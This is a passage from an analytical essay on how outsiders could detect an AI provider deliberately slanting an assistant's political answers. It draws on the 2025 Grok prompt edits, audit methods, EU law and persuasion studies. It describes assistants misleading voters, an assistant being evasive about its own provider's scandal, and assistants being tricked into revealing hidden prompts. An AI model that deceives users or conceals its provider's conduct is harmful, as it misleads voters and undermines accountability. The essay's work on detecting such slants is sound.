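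Differences between languages can also have mundane causes. Stanford HAI, a research institute, tested six chatbots on news from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. Nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, and those sites may give figures or quotations that differ from those in the local press.

### Why most flagged cases are innocent

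Suppose a monitor collects 1,000 anomalies over an election season, and five of them are deliberate. It uses a test to tell them apart, perhaps a checklist of whether an anomaly favours one side, began suddenly and persists after rewording. The test flags 80% of the deliberate cases and 10% of the rest.

The test therefore flags four of the five deliberate cases and about 99.5 of the 995 innocent ones. Of the roughly 103.5 flagged cases, only four (3.9%) are deliberate. A monitor that accused the provider after every positive result would be wrong about 24 times out of 25.

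The calculation is easier to extend in odds. Before the test, the odds that an anomaly is deliberate are 5 to 995, or 1 to 199. A positive result multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often deliberate cases test positive than innocent ones:

odds after = odds before × (0.8 / 0.1) = 8 to 199.

A second test with the same error rates would raise the odds to 64:199, or a 24% chance, and a third would raise them to 512:199, or 72%. By then the monitor would have missed about half of the deliberate cases, because each test misses a fifth of those that reach it.

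The multiplication is also valid only if the tests' mistakes are unrelated. If all three tests measure whether answers lean one way, an innocent error with a consistent direction will pass them all. In Forum AI's results on election prompts, 92% of ChatGPT's partisan answers leaned left, as did 90% of Gemini's and all of Claude's, while 76% of Grok's leaned right. A monitor could take any of those figures as evidence of design, but shared training data or the judges' own standards might also produce them.

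Testing the behaviour in a different way helps more. Forum AI prompted the assistants with two opposite claims, that voter ID laws protect democracy and that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with whichever claim it received, which suggests flattery. Grok took the right-wing position both times, so flattery can't explain its answers. They could still have several causes, including an instruction, the training data or an attempt to correct a left-wing lean.

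Starting from odds of 1 to 199 that an anomaly is deliberate, the monitor needs a combined likelihood ratio of about 3,800 to be 95% sure that it is. Tests of answers alone will seldom reach that ratio, but internal records might. If investigators would find a written instruction to slant the answer in half of all deliberate cases and in only one in 10,000 innocent cases, the likelihood ratio is 5,000, and finding such an instruction is enough alone to make a deliberate slant 96% likely.

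The starting odds matter as well. Where an owner has publicly promised to change certain answers, as Musk did, it would be odd to assume that only five anomalies in 1,000 are deliberate. If 50 were, about 30% of the anomalies flagged by the original test would be deliberate. But even 3.9% is enough to justify a closer look, because 104 cases is a manageable number to investigate and 1,000 may not be.

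### How two of Grok's instructions came to light

Two episodes in 2025 are unusually informative because the provider itself admitted that somebody had changed the assistant's instructions.

The Grok account on X replies publicly when a user tags it in a post. Someone edited its system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, according to the company statement reproduced in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). That day the account began telling people about "white genocide", the false claim that South Africa's white minority is the victim of an extermination campaign. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, counts dozens of such replies, some to posts on unrelated subjects.

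Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, quickly ridiculed xAI. He posted that he was sure the company would "provide a full and transparent explanation soon", then imitated Grok's habit of changing the subject. So a competitor did publicise the fault, consistent with the argument for competition, but only after ordinary users had found it.

xAI replied on the Thursday, less than two days after the edit. IT-Online quotes its statement that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke the company's internal policies. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the edit had got around the existing review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where the public could comment on every alteration. It also promised extra checks on employees'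 edits and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

The company did not name the person responsible or explain the motive. The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok had also questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and that xAI had not said whether the same edit was the cause. Outsiders therefore did not know how much of Grok's behaviour the company's confession covered.

In an earlier, less conspicuous episode in February 2025, Grok briefly suppressed sources critical of Musk and President Trump. xAI also blamed that on an unauthorised change. Grok could show users its reasoning, and some noticed that it referred to an instruction to ignore such sources.

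People discovered the May instruction through Grok's odd answers, and the February one because Grok's instructions were visible. Neither discovery depended on comparing Grok with another provider's assistant. A user who asked about baseball and got an answer about South Africa could tell something was wrong without consulting another assistant. In February, a comparison might have revealed that Grok left out names that other assistants mentioned, but a user could easily have attributed that to caution about living people. The text of the instruction was much stronger evidence that the omission was deliberate.

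The May instruction failed as propaganda because it affected answers to unrelated questions. Suppose an assistant gives a million answers a day. An instruction that leaks into 1% of them produces 10,000 answers a day that are visibly off the subject. An instruction that affects only answers about Holt's record might change 100 a day, each of which looks like a normal reply. Grok also replied in public, where people who hadn't asked the question could see the answers.

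An instruction to play down Holt's vote without stating anything false would be even subtler. A monitor that noticed the pattern would still have to rule out an innocent cause, since a model trained on local coverage of the closure could develop the same emphasis without any such instruction.

We can't tell from the two Grok cases how many more skillfully made slants went unnoticed, but they suggest that a system prompt is a bad place to hide one. Someone patient would train the slant into the model, where no user can read it.

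### Evidence from inside the company

Proving that a provider meant to deceive takes evidence of what changed, evidence that the change caused the slant, and evidence that somebody wanted that result. xAI's statement about the May incident gave some evidence of each, but it rests on the company's word. A slant can be deliberate without the company's approval, as when an employee secretly edits a prompt to push a political claim. If xAI's account is right, the May slant was deliberate but the company didn't authorise it.

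#### Instructions and version records

Published instructions are the easiest evidence to check. According to techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, of the major AI companies checked at the time, only xAI and Anthropic had published theirs. Grok's included an instruction to be "extremely skeptical". If Assistant A's provider published the assistant's instructions, a voter could search them for Holt's name.

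Not finding the name in the published prompt would prove little. Outsiders can't confirm that the provider uses that prompt, and the provider could put the slant in the model, the filters or the search index instead. People have sometimes tricked assistants into revealing their hidden prompts, which gives an independent check on the published one. But a model can invent a prompt, so several people should get the same wording in separate conversations before anyone relies on it.

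Version records show when a provider made a change. GitHub keeps a dated history of edits, so a monitor with saved answers can see whether the answers changed after the prompt did. This would help explain the shifts that monitors such as Cen and colleagues' have recorded. A provider that keeps its history private could rewrite it later. To guard against that, it could publish a hash of each prompt and model when it puts them into service. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different code. The code doesn't reveal the file's contents, but an auditor who later received the file could recompute the code and confirm that nobody had altered the file.

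#### Removing one part at a time

The best evidence of causation comes from an experiment that usually only the provider, or someone working with it, can run. An auditor restores the version of Assistant A that misled voters, asks about Holt 100 times, and then repeats the question with one component removed.

| Component removed | Likely cause if the false answer disappears |
|---|---|
| Search tool | A web source, such as the fake local news site |
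| Provider's instructions | An instruction |
| Output filter | A rule that blocks or rewrites answers |
| Latest round of training | Something the model learned in that round |

If 60 answers out of 100 are false with the provider's instructions in place and two are false without them, the instructions are almost certainly responsible. The auditor can then delete them line by line to find the line responsible. Components can also act together, as when the assistant has an instruction to prefer the fake news site. Removing either the instruction or the site then fixes the answer, so the auditor has to test combinations.

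Outsiders can run a limited version by switching off search where a product allows it, or by recording when an assistant searched. De la Fuente and colleagues recorded this for most of their models. Only about a third of the answers without citations were complete, probably because the model hadn't looked anything up. If a monitor finds a cluster of false answers about Holt among replies written without a search, the lack of a search is a plausible innocent explanation, which the monitor can identify before asking the provider.

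#### Evidence of purpose

An experiment can identify the line that causes a slant without showing whether its author intended it. An instruction telling an assistant that Holt voted for the closure would leave little doubt about intent, but a rule to "avoid unproven claims about candidates" might suppress Holt's defence of the vote by accident. Intent is even harder to infer from training data, because a company can have many reasons for buying one newspaper's archive and not another's.

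Investigators would then need internal messages, approval records and test results. Suppose the provider's own tests revealed the false claim about Holt in September, an engineer reported it, and a manager decided to leave it until after the election. The deception would be deliberate by October, even though nobody had written the false claim. Only the company's records, or a person who had seen them, could show that.

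Whistleblowers can explain the purpose of a slant, which logs often can't show, and they can direct an auditor to the right log. But a slant may have very few witnesses. One unnamed person's edit apparently changed Grok for everybody who tagged it, and the hidden loyalty in Forethought's scenario would not require any ordinary employee to know about it. A whistleblower's account is also much stronger with a document or recording behind it, as the Montesinos tape showed in Peru.

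A monitor without evidence from inside the provider can still publish what it has found. For example, it can prove that "Assistant A gave a false account of Holt's vote in 60 of 100 trials," and voters can use that information. It should say the provider did this on purpose only when it has inside evidence.

### What European law adds

The European Union will soon give outsiders a legal way to get some of that evidence. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services, making it the first AI assistant subject to the law's strictest rules.

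A service becomes eligible when it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Commission's list shows 159.1 million for ChatGPT, 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Microsoft's Bing (PPC Land, 2026). The companies supply these figures, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing the method. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* now reports about 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026. That figure includes only people who use ChatGPT's search features, so ChatGPT's total EU audience is presumably larger.

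In early December 2026, the additional duties under the EU's Digital Services Act do not yet bind OpenAI. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* allows four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) wrongly gave the end of November as the start date, and PPC Land gave the end of December.

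#### Assessments, audits and data

Once they do, OpenAI must assess the risks that ChatGPT poses to elections, public security and fundamental rights, among other things, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. It must do so every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). The duty covers risks from the service's "design or functioning", a phrase from the law quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. A slant could therefore require a remedy whether or not it was deliberate, and the Commission would not have to prove intent to demand one.

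Independent auditors must check OpenAI's compliance every year. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* describes their job as verifying that the risk assessments and remedies are adequate. An auditor might make a valuable finding, such as that OpenAI has no control over who edits its prompts, without examining what ChatGPT told voters about a particular candidate.

Regulators have stronger tools. The Commission gains powers to investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and any related system, and works with Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Either can demand data to check compliance. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

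*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two kinds of access for researchers. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks in the EU and how well the company is dealing with them. Under Article 40(12), researchers without that status, including those at nonprofits, can get whatever data is publicly accessible on the service's interface. On a social network that includes a great many posts, but it is much less clear what it includes for an assistant that answers each person in private.

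Only the first kind could help establish a cause. If Holt were standing for election in Ireland, a vetted researcher might ask for the dates and text of changes to ChatGPT's instructions, or for counts of how often it gave each account of the vote. The researcher would have to show that the request served research on a risk to elections, and OpenAI could invoke protections for trade secrets, which may well include its prompts and training methods.

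Experience with other services has been mixed. AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether the AI summaries in Google's search results draw readers away from news sites. In Germany, however, researchers had submitted only eight Article 40 applications to the national regulator by the end of 2025, and six had been withdrawn.

#### What falls outside the designation

The largest uncertainty is how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, drawing on reporting by Politico, argues that the designation covers the part of the product that retrieves information but perhaps not the part that converses. The law should cover a request for a list of candidates in a local election, but it may not cover a long conversation about which of them deserves a vote, where a slant could do more damage.

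Vermeulen and Lemoine read the decision more broadly. They note that it does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions and think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as a system related to search. The Commission's announcement gives their reading some support, since it calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and extends the Commission's investigative powers to related systems. But when The Next Web reported on the decision, the Commission had not published the full text, and experts said they could not tell exactly what OpenAI had to do.

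The label also matters for deliberate slant because calling ChatGPT a platform would have let OpenAI argue that it merely hosts other people's content, for which the law gives companies some protection from liability. The Commission avoided that argument, but João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, points out that ChatGPT also resembles a publisher of its own content, which the DSA has no category for.

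The designation applies only to ChatGPT. A researcher comparing the internal records of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would have no equivalent right to Claude's or Gemini's records under this decision. Grok is a different case because it is built into X, which the Commission regulates as a platform. A Commission source quoted by Agence Europe said that ChatGPT would have been classified differently if it had also been part of a social network. The Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommendation systems in January 2026.

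Another EU law, the AI Act, may fill part of the gap. It obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the experts who advised on it listed large-scale manipulation as one of those risks. According to The Next Web, the Commission began enforcement at the end of August by questioning companies about their security procedures. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, thinks the guidance pays more attention to existential risks than to fundamental rights, so it is uncertain how closely anyone will examine political slant under it.

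Neither law would help voters in Holt's state, because the election is American. Even in the EU, the process may be too slow to help voters before they vote. The Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million in May 2026, 19 months after opening proceedings, and the DSA sets no deadline for finishing a case. A vetted researcher might get an answer sooner, but until the rules take effect, nobody can know which of ChatGPT's records OpenAI will hand over or how long that will take.

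## Compare the check with those on open platforms

The chokepoint argument depends on lies being easier to catch on open platforms, where opponents can see and answer them. But open platforms carry many falsehoods that nobody corrects in time. So even if comparing assistants is a weak check, it could still work better than the checks people already rely on.

### What a deceiver needs

A propagandist can open a social media account in a minute, but then has to win or buy an audience. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) treat reaching people as half of persuasion, since voters must receive a message before they can accept it. In two experiments with 10,417 people, a chatbot arguing for a policy changed opinions about as much as a video or campaign advertisement did. They estimated that a campaign would pay $48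 to $74 per persuaded voter using chatbots, compared with $100 using its usual methods. But they doubted that campaigns could get enough voters to talk to a chatbot.

A provider already has an audience, because its users come with questions. But Assistant A can mislead voters about Holt only if they ask about Holt or something related, whereas a post can reach people who never thought to ask.

The provider also starts with more trust than an unknown account. In a British survey after the 2024 election, 87% of people who had used chatbots for political information rated them accurate. In an experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people answering questions on subjects such as physics and probability followed AI advice 83% of the time and human advice 65% of the time.

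The clearest advantage of open platforms is that they allow rebuttal. Holt's campaign can reply under a false post but not in a private chat. Still, many people will scroll past the post before the reply appears, and the platform may show the post to far more people than the reply.

Secrecy is harder to compare. Anyone can save a public post, but outsiders usually can't recover an assistant's past answers unless somebody saved them. However, a social network is partly private too, because its ranking system determines who sees each post. Metaxa and Engler conclude from two decades of experience that researchers can't rely on technology companies to share the data they need.

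A monitor can ask an assistant any question as often as its budget allows, but nobody can query a social network to find out what it showed undecided voters in Holt's state last Tuesday. A monitor can also cover the five leading assistants, but not the millions of accounts on an open platform. Assistants are therefore easier to watch than open platforms for someone who starts early and knows what to ask, but harder to investigate afterwards.

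### Why propaganda usually fails

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has collected evidence that mass persuasion usually fails. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) summarises his findings that people are sceptical of new claims, particularly when these conflict with their beliefs or come from unfamiliar sources, and that most propaganda and advertising campaigns have achieved little. If persuasion by assistants usually fails too, a slant might do little harm even if nobody detected it.

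Voters may have little reason to suspect an assistant of lying about a county councillor's record. Most have no prior belief about how a councillor voted years ago, so a lie about it wouldn't contradict anything they know. The assistant is a familiar source that has been right about other things. Because the voter asked the question, the answer doesn't look like an attempt to persuade.

Maynard adds that people judge a speaker by signs that are hard for humans to fake. Someone who talks fluently about a complicated subject has usually studied it, and someone who takes trouble over another person's problem usually cares about it. A language model easily produces fluent and attentive answers, whether or not they are true. People also discount what a salesperson tells them because they know about the commission. An assistant has no visible stake in the answer, although its provider may have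 one.

This is a hypothesis, and Maynard explicitly excludes deliberate manipulation from it. Maynard also notes that much human scepticism is learned. People became warier of advertising over the twentieth century and could become warier of assistants.

The experiments on consistently wrong assistants suggest that such learning would require feedback. When participants found out the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow an always-wrong assistant only 21% of the time and an always-right one 67% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the always-wrong one 48% of the time. Their trust started high and fell only when they saw evidence of errors, which voters seldom get.

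Mercier's argument is more convincing about votes than about beliefs. Many people who believe the lie about Holt will vote for Holt anyway out of party loyalty. The lie matters most for voters with weak party loyalties, and in a close race there may be enough of them to change the result.

### What AI can persuade people to believe and do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion, which involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers told the models to argue for a position and measured participants' agreement with it before and after. The conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 percentage points across the conditions tested. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would raise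 this to 15.9 points.

Conversation with an AI model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later, so a provider trying to influence an election would do better to slant its answers in the last few weeks. That would also leave less time to expose the slant.

Most of the persuasion came from facts, or claims presented as facts. Telling the model to supply information worked better than strategies such as storytelling and appeals to moral values, but it also made some models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under this instruction and 78% under the others. Falsehood itself did not seem to help, because one model became no more persuasive when researchers told it to invent information. A provider could therefore slant opinion with a large number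 of mostly true claims, which would be harder to expose than a lie about Holt's vote.

Changing opinions is different from changing behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

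The instructions that changed opinions most were different from those that produced the most signatures. Signing also increased mainly among people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among those who did not. This suggests that Assistant A could also hurt Holt by encouraging people who already prefer the opponent to vote, while answering the questions of Holt's supporters without encouraging them to vote. Every statement could be true, so a monitor would have to compare how the assistant treated the two groups.

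The researchers paid participants in both sets of experiments, and say such long conversations may be hard to get in ordinary life. Evidence on actual use supports them. According to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seeking information, writing and processing documents make up 89.5% of what users ask for in political conversations with AI. A slant would therefore more often appear as a sentence in a summary or a draft letter than as an argument. Such a sentence would probably persuade less than a nine-minute debate, but the user would have less reason to question it.

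#### Arguing for conspiracy theories

If people could tell when an AI was arguing for something false, they would have some protection without comparing assistants. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, tested this on 2,724 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o then argued for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

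| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.8 | −11.2 |

In the first two experiments, the truth had no significant advantage on average. Participants also thought the AI promoting a conspiracy theory gave better arguments and was more collaborative than the one debunking it. They considered both about equally unbiased, and their trust in AI rose more after the conversation that misled them.

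The third experiment is more encouraging, because instructing the model to be accurate removed over half the effect of its arguments for a conspiracy theory. But only the provider can add that instruction and keep it there, and the model could still mislead people by choosing true facts and leaving out their context.

The participants had chosen theories they were unsure about, so the results provide little evidence about firm believers or sceptics. They apply quite well to the Holt case, though, because few voters have firm beliefs about a county council vote.

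#### Learning facts from ordinary assistants

Assistants that nobody has slanted seem to inform people about as well as search engines do. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which British participants researched topics such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount, and the chatbot users finished 6% to 10% faster. *AI chatbots and political learning* (Taylor and Richey) also reports no substantial difference in learning between ChatGPT and Google in experiments on US crime rates and vaccine safety.

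Luettgau and colleagues got the same result when they told GPT-4o to be persuasive, which seems to conflict with the persuasion experiments. This may be because participants in Luettgau's study were looking for facts and asked their own questions. The instruction also gave the model a randomly chosen side, so opposite effects could have cancelled out in the averages. A provider slanting its assistant would push everyone the same way. The researchers note that they didn't test a strongly biased model and that one might change beliefs more.

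These studies are good evidence that getting political information from AI is not harmful in itself, though people who come to trust an AI because its answers are reliable would be more likely to believe slanted ones.

### How assistants handled foreign propaganda

In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard compared how AI assistants and search engines handled 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or allied groups had already spread. For each story they wrote one neutral question and one that treated the story as true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, and to the search engines Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex.

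An answer counted as a debunking only if it corrected the story at the start, analysed the claim or its source accurately and reached the right conclusion. The assistants met this standard about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise of the monastery question.

For the comparison with search, NPR counted an AI answer as a failure only if it did nothing to challenge the story. A search failed if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the story uncritically. The assistants failed less often than the search engines, even though a search engine passed if it showed one good link, whether or not a user would have clicked on it. But an AI answer could also pass without being much use. When asked about a fabricated magazine report, Meta AI repeated the story and raised doubts only in its sixth paragraph.

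The AI summaries at the top of search results debunked most of the stories, but less often than the assistants did, and they failed more often than the ordinary links below them. Google's summaries usually debunked the stories, Bing's usually did not, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Google showed a summary for all but three of the questions, and Bing for fewer than half. Someone who looks up a false post may therefore be better off asking an assistant or reading the links than stopping at the summary.

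Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the failed answers contained useful context. The test was small, in English, and limited to lies that NewsGuard had already investigated and that none of the six providers had an interest in spreading. It shows that assistants can resist outsiders' propaganda, but not whether a provider could spread its own undetected. The stories were also international news with published fact-checks, unlike an obscure local subject such as Holt's vote.

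Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better answer. This is an easy way to catch an honest mistake, but an assistant instructed to lie about Holt would probably repeat the lie, and the voter would then think she had checked it.

Exposing failures can lead companies to change their products. After NPR gave Microsoft the questions on which Bing's summaries had failed, Bing no longer produced summaries for those questions. Google said it had updated some of its answers. But removing summaries for a few known questions may leave similar failures elsewhere, so a monitor should test related questions before concluding that the problem is gone.

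### Whether exposure reaches the people deceived

Corrections can work very well under good conditions. After GPT-4o had promoted a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it had misled them and gave them a second conversation, in which an AI rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation.

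Every misled participant immediately received a detailed correction and had to show that they understood it. Few real corrections would meet those conditions. A newspaper report about Assistant A would not reach many of the people who had read the lie, and the rest might not remember what the assistant had told them about Holt, let alone know which of its other answers to doubt.

Exposure could also protect people by prompting them to stop using an assistant. A test came in February 2026, when OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon and Anthropic declined one. Sensor Tower (2026) reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in one day, on 28 February. From then until 3 March, uninstalls averaged 200% more than in the previous 30 days, and Claude overtook ChatGPT in US downloads.

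These percentages describe the increase in uninstalls, not the share of users who left. If one user in 1,000 normally uninstalled the app each day, a 295% rise would mean about four in 1,000. The campaign group QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million participants, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. That is less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users at the time, and the count includes people who had only pledged to stop or shared news of the boycott.

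ChatGPT was already losing share to its competitors before the scandal. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* puts its share of daily US users at 57% in August 2025 and 42% in February 2026, a loss of 2.5 points a month. Apptopia's figure for April was 38.1%. If the figures are comparable, the share fell by about two points a month after the scandal, no faster than before. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that consumer use grew in the first quarter, but OpenAI has an interest in reporting growth, and the boycott covered only the last month of that period.

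The episode concerned a contract, and nobody had shown that ChatGPT was lying to its users. A proven lie might drive more of them away. But the contract was front-page news that people could understand without technical evidence, so a dispute over what an assistant left out of its answers about a county councillor would probably drive away fewer. Users who do leave may still hold the false belief.

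Still, the rush to Claude suggests that an honest provider can gain many users quickly once the public knows how it differs from its rivals. Such gains affect the price of silence in Besley and Prat's model.

### When an assistant answers questions about itself

A voter who hears that Assistant A has been lying may well ask Assistant A whether it's true. The provider can prepare for this. A flat denial would be risky, because a user could save it and a newspaper could disprove it. It would be safer to say that some users had reported an inaccuracy about a local candidate and that the provider regularly improves its product. Both statements could be true without revealing that the false answer was deliberate. The assistant could also omit the story from its news summaries, much as Grok was instructed in February 2025 to ignore sources critical of its owner.

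A social network can also bury posts about its own scandals, but its users can still see other people discussing the scandals, whereas an assistant's users see only its answer.

This kind of slant is unusually easy to test because the monitor knows in advance which subject each provider would want to play down. The monitor can list ten well-documented facts about a scandal at each company and count how many each assistant mentions. Suppose Assistant A mentions four facts about its own provider's scandal, while rival assistants mention eight on average. On scandals at other companies, Assistant A averages seven and its rivals average eight, not counting the rivals' answers about their own companies. Assistant A mentions four fewer facts than its rivals in the first case and one fewer in the second, so it leaves out about three more when the scandal is its own provider's. Subtracting the second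 gap corrects for an assistant that writes shorter answers on every subject.

Like any comparison between assistants, the test would miss a scandal that they all play down, such as one involving the whole industry.

### One lie in both settings

Suppose that somebody wants voters to believe that Holt voted to close the hospital, and starts ten days before the election.

#### A false post

On an open platform, the propagandist posts the claim from an account that looks like a local newspaper and pays to promote it. About 100,000 voters see it on the first day. Most don't know the account, and Holt's supporters doubt the claim at once. One of them sends it to Holt's campaign, which replies that evening with a link to the council's minutes. Other users repeat the reply, and a reporter writes about the fake newspaper.

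By then the claim has spread in copies that don't include the reply. The propagandist can abandon the account and open another. The public knows what the lie was and when it appeared, but nobody may ever find out who paid for it.

#### One slanted assistant

Assistant A's provider adds an instruction to the assistant's system prompt. Voters receive the lie one at a time as they ask about Holt, so there is no burst of activity. By election day, 20,000 voters have asked. Holt's campaign may not hear about the lie for a week, unless someone there thinks to ask Assistant A about the vote.

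A monitor with the question on its list would catch the lie on the first day, because the other assistants give the right answer and the minutes confirm it. It would also know which company's product to investigate, whereas the reporter doesn't learn whom to investigate for the fake newspaper. Without such a monitor, the lie is exposed only if a voter compares answers and saves the false one, and voters already misled won't see a correction unless they come across one elsewhere.

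A simple formula shows which differences matter most. Let N be the number of people who receive the lie and b the share who believe it. Let c be the share of those believers who see a correction before they vote, and e the share of these whom it convinces. The number still deceived on election day is

N × b × (1 − c × e).

All the values in the table are invented, but one of them, the 50% of people who believe an assistant, is close to the 48% who followed a consistently wrong assistant without feedback.

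| Setting | Receive the lie | Believe it | See a correction | Accept the correction | Still deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False post | 100,000 | 10% | 50% | 60% | 7,000 |
| Assistant A alone | 20,000 | 50% | 10% | 60% | 9,400 |
| Assistant A, with a correction sent to its users | 20,000 | 50% | 90% | 60% | 4,600 |
| Every assistant | 50,000 | 50% | 5% | 60% | 24,250 |

With these values, Assistant A deceives more people than the post does, although the post reaches five times as many. The result depends mainly on trust. If fewer than about 37% of Assistant A's users believed the lie, the post would deceive more people. Correcting more users would also help, and the provider is best placed to do this because it can keep a record of who received the false answer. A rule that required providers to correct serious errors in the user's own chat history would create conditions like those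 in which corrections worked best in the experiments. These corrections couldn't reach people who had asked without logging in, and a dishonest provider would comply only if somebody had already proved the error.

#### A slant that every assistant shares

Now suppose all the assistants take the claim from the same fake local news site, so comparing them reveals nothing. The number of voters who receive the lie rises to 50,000, and fewer of them see a correction because no assistant supplies one.

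Open platforms do better here because the propagandist can run hundreds of accounts that repeat the claim but can't stop Holt's campaign from posting the minutes. The fake site is also public, so the campaign can find it by searching for Holt's name and ask the assistants' providers to stop using it. Once those few companies agree, they can correct the answer for everyone who asks later, faster than anyone could remove every copy of a post.

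If the providers have instead agreed to lie, there is no public page to find and nobody willing to make the repair. An open platform is then the most useful check on the assistants, because voters can publicly post the answers they received and compare them with the minutes. This works only if the platform is independent of the providers. A company that owns both an assistant and a social network could slant the answers and hide the complaints, and a government that can give orders to every provider can usually give them to the platforms too.
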